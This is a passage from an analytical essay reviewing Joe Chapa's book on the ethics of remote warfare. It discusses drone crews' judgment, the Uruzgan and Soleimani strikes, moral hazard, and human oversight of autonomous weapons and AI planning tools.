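A pilot whom Chapa calls Captain Andy described supporting a ground force in a firefight. The two sides were about 75 metres apart, and the JTAC, who was under fire, had become confused and disoriented. He sent the crew a standard attack briefing, called a 9-line, with the coordinates of friendly forces. The sensor operator felt at once that something was wrong. The crew went back over the location with the JTAC, then told him, "hey, you gave us a 9-line for yourself", and explained where the enemy really was. Andy concluded that a robot would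 have fired at the coordinates it received.

Procedure deserves some of the credit, along with the crew's instincts. Crews and controllers are supposed to confirm targets together because people under fire make mistakes. A crew could easily have done this carelessly, but here the sensor operator's unease led them to check again. The crew's own safety probably helped too. Another pilot, Lieutenant Clifton, told Chapa that it is much easier to stay calm and keep the whole situation in mind in a ground control station than in a fighter jet.

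In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow reasoned that because remote operators are in no danger, it is "more plausible to expect them to follow orders" from people far away, and to wait for those orders. Chapa contrasts this prediction with crews' own accounts. Clifton says he objected to three strikes that would have been legal, and each time the JTAC agreed to hold off. A sensor operator, Master Sergeant Sean, recalls crews who worried about civilians, persuaded the JTAC to wait, and later hit the target in open ground without harming anyone else.

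These accounts refute the idea that crews fire whenever someone asks them to. They are less effective against Sparrow, because a pilot who declines a JTAC's clearance is not disobeying an order, and we can infer little from his refusal about how he would respond to an order from his own commander. Sparrow was also comparing remote crews with people who fight in danger, and Chapa's interviews include no such group. Safety might give a crew time both to question a request and to wait for instructions.

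### What crews cannot see or decide

Chapa concedes that remote crews cannot judge as well as the raiders in Abbottabad could. He quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, as warning that people who look at a screen think they know what is going on, but know only what they see in two dimensions. Crews also depend on their organisation. Many, but not all, of the people Chapa interviewed said their commanders would support a pilot who held back. Cameras and radios do not help a pilot whose commander punishes restraint, and Chapa does not assume that every country that buys these aircraft will give its crews the same freedom.

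Rinehart's review in The Strategy Bridge therefore goes too far when it reports that crews have a much smaller judgment gap than "traditional soldiers". Chapa's chapter does not support this as a general claim, since soldiers on the ground can usually see far more of their surroundings. He says only that a distant crew may sometimes understand a situation better than the friendly troops on the ground, especially when those troops are under fire, as Andy's JTAC was.

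Chapa settles on a comparison with traditionally piloted aircraft. Captain Shaun, who had flown both remotely and traditionally piloted aircraft, once watched two people from an MC-12, an unarmed surveillance plane with its crew aboard, at 15,000 feet over Afghanistan. Analysts thought the two were planting a bomb in a culvert, and others began to prepare an attack by a different aircraft. Shaun's crew had doubts and repeatedly delayed the attack. When the two walked up to a pair of adults, the crew saw from the difference in size that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water through.

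A soldier beside the road would have known this immediately. Shaun was aboard the plane but had no such advantage, because he too was relying on a camera from high above. He told Chapa that stopping a strike is easier when he flies a Reaper, because he then controls the weapon as well as the camera. His account makes it plausible that remote crews can judge about as well as other aircrew, and sometimes better, but one pilot's experience can't establish it.

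### The strikes that nobody stopped

Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees also described being directed to attack but stopping or delaying the strike when something "did not feel right". All 22 were convinced that they had prevented civilian casualties or other unintended damage.

About one in five is an impressive proportion, but Campo had asked whether people had ever come close to firing without going through with it, which invites stories of restraint. To know how reliable crews are, we would also need to know how often they had doubts and fired anyway, and how often they had no doubts and were wrong. Crews cannot always supply the second number, because they may never learn whom they hit. If a strike had killed the children at the culvert, Shaun might still believe they had been planting a bomb.

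Chapa acknowledges this problem in his review of Lee's book on British crews. He warns that Lee asked people for their most memorable experiences, so the stories cannot show how often such things happen. Chapa also mentions a 2011 strike in which a British Reaper crew hit a vehicle with women and children inside, thinking it was full of explosives.

The best-documented contrary case is a US attack in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. US special forces near the village of Khod mistook three civilian vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. A Predator crew in Nevada was watching the vehicles. Army helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*.

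A US Army general's investigation found the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He concluded that the crew had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). A military press release on DVIDS also blames command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless. McChrystal punished six officers.

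By Chapa's measure, the judgment gap in Uruzgan was small, because the ground commander had waited several hours before the attack and the crew had live video and could pass on what they saw. A small gap makes good judgment possible but does not guarantee it. The pilot's right to refuse a shot protected no one, because the Predator did not fire. Its crew did harm by misdescribing what they saw to people who trusted them. The helicopter crews who did fire were physically present and did not prevent the mistake either, so the case gives no simple reason to prefer pilots aboard their aircraft.

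It also shows why emotional engagement is an incomplete answer to the video-game account, since people who care about one side of a battle may judge the other side unfairly. Campo found that crews responded most strongly to the safety of friendly troops. If the Nevada crew believed that the convoy was about to attack American soldiers, concern for those soldiers may have made them readier to see fighters in the vehicles.

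The geographer Derek Gregory writes in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, that the Uruzgan strike has become a central focus for critics of remote warfare. It is unconfirmed whether Chapa discusses the strike in his book. The publisher's description mentions the killing of Soleimani but not Uruzgan, and the reviews by Rinehart, Kuennen and Cronshaw do not mention the strike. Chapa's 2021 chapter, which makes his case for the crews' judgment, also omits it.

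## What reviewers accepted and what they found missing

The reviewers of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* had different backgrounds. Kuennen was an Air Force captain who taught officer candidates at a university in New Mexico. Cronshaw is a Baptist pastor and Australian Army chaplain who wrote for a chaplaincy journal. Rinehart had already published a book on American drone strikes in the Middle East and Africa, and Coyne is an economist at George Mason University. Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews published short notices for the book trade. Jonathan Alexander reviewed the book in 2024 for the *Naval War College Review*, and the publisher quotes a statement in the *Journal of Military Ethics* that Chapa fills "an important lacuna in the literature".

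The reviewers agree most about Chapa's authority. Kuennen considers the book unique among comparable works because Chapa is both a trained philosopher and a veteran of remote combat. Rinehart sees its biggest contribution as a primary source. Several reviewers also accept Chapa's correction of the stereotypes about crews. Coyne's agreement is especially valuable because he has broader doubts about war and just war theory than the others. He finds that Chapa "convincingly shows" that crews do not, at least systematically, treat killing as a video game. He also accepts that drones differ only in degree from long-range rifles and other weapons that put distance between combatants. The reviewers' complaints mostly concern matters that a pilot's experience cannot settle.

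### Whether drones make war too easy

According to Publishers Weekly, Chapa raises but then avoids the question of whether remote weapons will encourage leaders to fight "more wars more often." Rinehart wanted to know whether the United States had used its drones ethically in the war on terror, and how it could use them better.

Both complaints draw on the moral hazard argument. In insurance, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to war in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a 2012 essay for the *New York Times*. They begin with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who seduces a queen and seizes a throne once a ring of invisibility lets him get away with it. Kaag and Kreps argue that, similarly, a government's ability to kill people without losing troops does not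 mean that it should. A president has much less reason to hesitate before sending drones than before sending soldiers, because he has to answer to the public when soldiers die.

Kaag and Kreps also worry, in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, that accurate weapons may let policymakers "become lax in their moral decision-making" about whom to target. An accurate strike does no good if officials had a poor reason for choosing the target, and Kaag and Kreps contrast the exactness of the weapons with the vagueness of terms such as "terrorist" and "contingent threat".

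David Cortright, a scholar of peace studies, worried that having drones available might weaken moral and political restraints on the use of force. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), he had to make clear that he was not objecting to keeping soldiers safe. The criticisms above are not objections to that either.

In a note to his 2014 essay for CIMSEC, Chapa calls Kaag and Kreps's argument well grounded in the just war tradition and "one of the stronger arguments" against remote weapons. He answers it as he answers Kahn, by denying that remote war is without risk. But their argument works even if remote war carries some risk, as long as drones make it noticeably easier for leaders to use force. It works best in places such as Yemen, where a drone could strike without a large American force on the ground.

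Chapa's division between strategic and tactical questions suggests another reply, that the policy is at fault and not the weapon. A president who bombs a country he should have left alone does wrong whichever aircraft he sends, but this does not answer the claim that he would not have bombed it if he had had to risk a pilot. A weapon that makes bad decisions more likely may need special controls even if every crew uses it well.

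Whether drones have changed policy is harder to establish. An essay in Providence (2016), a magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, argues that President Obama used armed drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways that he had not used manned aircraft, and arguably would not have. A reviewer in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) thinks the policy goals came first, and technology caught up to what the United States already wanted to do. Chapa's history is closer to the second view. According to Kirkus Reviews, he traces the rise of the Predator to the change after 9/11 from fighting states to hunting individuals, which heavy bombers and artillery were badly suited to do.

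The two accounts are compatible. The United States fired cruise missiles at bin Laden in 1998, so it wanted to kill particular people before it had armed drones. But it fired such missiles rarely, and later carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan alone. The policy probably created a demand for the weapon, and the weapon then made the policy easy to continue. This doesn't show that the additional strikes were wrong. Fear of casualties can also stop governments from fighting when they should, for example to prevent a massacre, and drones would weaken that fear. The moral hazard argument therefore supports stricter control over decisions to use force better than it supports giving up drones.

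Chapa came close to accepting the argument in a 2024 lecture on autonomous weapons. People often say that the United States needs such weapons to deter China. Chapa asked what would stop it from also using them in small conflicts in the Middle East or Africa, where that justification does not apply. He answered that the national security establishment must have "the self-discipline" to use the weapons only for the purpose that justified buying them. He thus grants that governments may be tempted to use a weapon because they have it. However, Kaag and Kreps expect leaders to lack this self-discipline when using force has few drawbacks for them.

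### The killing of Qasem Soleimani

The book's most prominent test of these ideas is the American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. On 3 January 2020, a Reaper fired two missiles at his vehicle near Baghdad's airport, killing him, four Iranian officers and five members of Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces. *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) describes this as the first time a state had used an armed drone against a high-level official of another state on the territory of a third.

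The Pentagon said Soleimani was "actively developing plans to attack" Americans, but also that he was responsible for hundreds of past deaths. President Trump said the strike would save American lives and "deliver American justice". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo insisted that the threat was imminent, but Defense Secretary Mark Esper acknowledged that he had seen no specific evidence of danger to American embassies. Attorney General William Barr called imminence "something of a red herring".

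Neither Rinehart nor Cronshaw reports Chapa's verdict on the strike that killed Soleimani. But Cronshaw reports Chapa's conditions for attacking high-value individuals, and these rule out some of the official reasons for the strike. If the licence to kill comes from the need to stop an unjust threat, punishment cannot justify a strike, and Soleimani's past attacks could count only as evidence of what he would do next. The government would also have to show that killing him was necessary to stop future attacks, which his subordinates might have carried out without him. It would have to weigh the danger of a wider war too. Five days after the strike, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

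The Reaper crew could do little about any of this. They could check that they had the right vehicle and that no bystanders were near it, but their cameras could not show them what Soleimani was planning. Enemark notes that it remains unclear what the operators understood about the kind of violence they were carrying out. Chapa's emphasis on crews is least helpful here, because even perfect judgment by the crew would not have justified a strike that officials in Washington ordered for a bad reason.

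Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, doubted that the laws of war were the right standard. Neither the United States nor Iran seemed to think it was at war with the other. She concluded that human rights law applied and that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life. Someone who agrees with her would want something like Kahn's policing rules.

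The case is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it may seem. American forces in the region also had crewed aircraft that could have hit a car, and Trump had good reason to expect Iran to retaliate against American troops within its reach.

### Who applies the tests, and what they count

Coyne doubts that anyone can reliably apply discrimination, proportionality and necessity. Many of a strike's harms and benefits appear only afterwards, and people value them differently. A strike may lead a victim's relatives to become terrorists years later. Leaders who decide to fight also tend to see their own actions as just. After Soleimani's death, some American allies spoke of self-defence while Iraq's prime minister called it an assassination, and the three tests do not specify who should settle such disagreements.

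Chapa gives a partial answer in a 2024 lecture. He imagines a commander with two plans for killing the same important target. The first would also kill one civilian, and the second would kill two. Both plans may be proportionate, but only the first meets the requirement of necessity, which is to achieve the aim in the least harmful way. The commander can compare the plans without putting an exact value on the target or on a civilian's life. But this comparison doesn't help him decide whether to strike at all, and it doesn't address the problem of leaders judging their own case.

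Chapa could fairly add that these difficulties affect every weapon. Coyne seems to agree, since he concludes that if drones are just another tool of war, people who feel uneasy about drones should think harder about war. He cites the economist Kenneth Boulding, who wrote in 1937 that aircraft had left attack as the only means of "defence". Boulding's claim is awkward for Chapa, who defines war as the defence of a community. A government that sends Reapers over several distant countries can call all its strikes defence, and the definition alone doesn't tell us when the government is wrong.

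Coyne's most specific objection to drones is that they terrify the people who live under them. He quotes David Rohde, a journalist who spent seven months as a prisoner of the Taliban and found the drones "terrifying". Rohde explained that people on the ground cannot tell whom a drone is following, and that the buzz of its propeller is "a constant reminder of imminent death". Both the Taliban and innocent people in the area felt this terror.

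This fear is closely connected to the Reaper's ability to watch a place for many hours, which Chapa values because it helps crews judge well before they fire. Each of those hours may frighten a family below, who have no way of knowing that the crew are careful. Chapa asks crews to respect the dignity of people in the target area, but that respect doesn't comfort someone who can only hear an engine.

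Crews and commanders can easily miss this harm when they judge proportionality in the usual way, by asking what a particular missile will do. The fear comes mostly from aircraft that don't fire that day. To count it, officials would have to weigh the harm of the whole campaign, including months of surveillance, against what the campaign achieves. Nothing in just war theory prevents this, but the question is one for those who order the campaign, and Chapa writes mainly about drone crews. The answer would also vary from place to place, since villagers under attack by an armed group might be glad to hear a drone. One prisoner's testimony cannot show how most people feel.

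### Sensor operators and other remote fighters

Rinehart thinks Chapa could have said more about sensor operators. Press coverage usually focuses on pilots, and she wanted a fuller account of what sensor operators contribute to decisions and of their ethical views.

Chapa's interviews support her. In Captain Andy's story, the sensor operator was the first to feel that something was wrong with the coordinates. In the US Air Force, sensor operators are enlisted and pilots are officers, so a sensor operator may find it harder to object. The sensor operator also has to hold the laser on a person the pilot has decided to kill. If a pilot may refuse a controller's clearance, readers will want to know what a sensor operator may do when the pilot wants to fire and the operator does not.

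Kuennen would have liked more about people other than drone crews who fight remotely. Chapa's last chapter imagines cyber operators attacking from Fort Meade in Maryland, bomber crews firing AI-enabled cruise missiles from far away, and fighter pilots sending swarms of autonomous drones ahead of them. Kuennen asks how a cyber operator, for example, would carry out the moral deliberation Chapa describes in drone crews.

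The judgment gap gives at least a partial answer. Suppose an operator plants code that will shut off the electricity to an air defence site several months later. She cannot watch the site in the meantime, and by then the army may have moved its radar and a hospital may be drawing power from the same line. Unless she can recheck the target and cancel the attack, she is more like the naval officer who fired cruise missiles at Khost than like a Reaper crew. Cronshaw also thinks Chapa's discussion applies to cyber operators, as well as to remote submarines and ground vehicles, but he regards AI-enabled weapons as "another and different category" that needs fresh thinking.

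### AI and the judgment gap

Chapa warns in the last chapter that AI-powered, semi-autonomous systems could widen the judgment gap. Someone who launches a weapon that will later choose among possible targets applies their judgment before knowing what the weapon will find. Chapa concludes that everyone from privates to elected officials "will need more training and preparation in ethics, not less" (p. 196, quoted by Cronshaw and Rinehart).

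Chapa also expects that a war against an equally powerful enemy would be faster, with less control of the air and less use of radio signals. This matters for his defence of the Reaper, which, as Enemark points out, has been useful mainly against technologically weak enemies that could not contest the airspace. A crew can't watch a target for hours if the enemy shoots down the aircraft, or decline a shot at the last moment if the enemy jams the link. The small judgment gap thus depends on the kind of enemy as well as the technology, and a stronger enemy would give armies a reason to let machines decide more.

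In his 2024 lecture, Chapa thought that machines could meet the traditional tests most easily in the air, where there are few objects and civilians are rarely close to an enemy fighter. At sea, a machine could tell an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship, but it would have trouble if the enemy used fishing boats for military purposes. Land was the hardest setting, because a tank might be in the desert or beside a school, and a sensor picks up houses and railways as well as military vehicles. Chapa therefore recommended that Western countries develop autonomous weapons first for the easier settings and keep human judgment for problems such as the fishing boats.

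This order of priorities is sensible, but he may be too confident about the air. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an advanced radar system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The case shows that telling aircraft apart can be difficult in a real fight and that an error can be catastrophic, although human beings made this mistake and a machine might have avoided it.

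Chapa has also attacked the slogan that a human will always be "in the loop". In *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons is Necessary?* (2024), he writes that this has never been general Pentagon policy, and that the only such commitment he has found concerns nuclear weapons. He thinks the phrase is ambiguous. A fighter pilot identifies a target as hostile before firing an AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile. The missile then flies to a chosen area, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. There is a human in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's final approach. Chapa would rather decide first what people should do, and then ask where machines can help.

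Others have since reached similar conclusions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, urges the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by this standard and ask how far people keep control over the whole process. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, criticizes the terms of the international debate. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long history of weapons that distance people from the harm they do but don't fundamentally change the morality of using them. This view is closer to Chapa's approach than to Cronshaw's "different category".

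Chapa's judgment gap is arguably a better tool than the loop, because it focuses on how much can change after a person's last decision. But the Pentagon directive he cites is vaguer. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Chapa admits, does not define "appropriate". Three senior defence officials decide whether a weapon meets the standard, once before formal development and again before fielding. Coyne's worry about people who judge their own side also applies to these officials.

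The effect of autonomous weapons on the people who use them is also unknown. A student at the lecture asked whether such weapons would make their users apathetic. Chapa replied that people had guessed wrongly about drone crews, and that he did not want to wait ten years before studying the question this time. As support, he said that rates of high risk for post-traumatic stress are "exactly the same" among drone crews and other aircrew, but the evidence is disputed and does not justify so firm a claim. He suspects that the user of an autonomous weapon will feel less connected to the killing than a drone pilot does, because the pilot, though far away, releases the missile himself, while the user may be several steps removed.

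### Training people to use AI

Rinehart wanted to know what the additional ethical training would look like. Chapa's most detailed later work on training covers staff officers, not weapons crews. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe exercises at the Marine Command and Staff College in which a small number of students could use a large language model to plan operations. The students used it most at the beginning, when analysing the mission and wanting many ideas. They also used it more outside their own specialties; an artillery officer was keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. When students worked in small groups, they often asked one another instead.

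Chapa and Cantu recommend checkpoints at which planners must compare their work with the model's. These could make officers examine their assumptions, but the exercises measured how often students used the model and how useful they found it, not whether it caused them to make mistakes. The finding about specialties is also slightly worrying because the students relied on the model most where they were least able to notice its errors, whereas the crews in Chapa's best examples caught errors because they knew their work well.

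Kuennen answers Rinehart more directly in his 2023 article on character and responsible AI. He argues that technical literacy is not enough, and that the Pentagon should pay attention to the motives and perceptions of operators who depend on AI. He recommends critical discussion, practice with AI in complicated situations and reminders of the Pentagon's ethical principles, starting before officers are commissioned.

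Chapa returned to the subject in 2026 with *AI For The Rest of Us*, which Air University Press announced in August. He expects cheap sensors to produce so much data that commanders will find it harder to see what is happening. AI might help them make sense of the data, but he warns that careless use could make them overconfident. The Uruzgan strike illustrates this risk, because the ground commander relied on other people's descriptions of a video, and a future commander may rely in the same way on a machine's summary of a thousand sensors.
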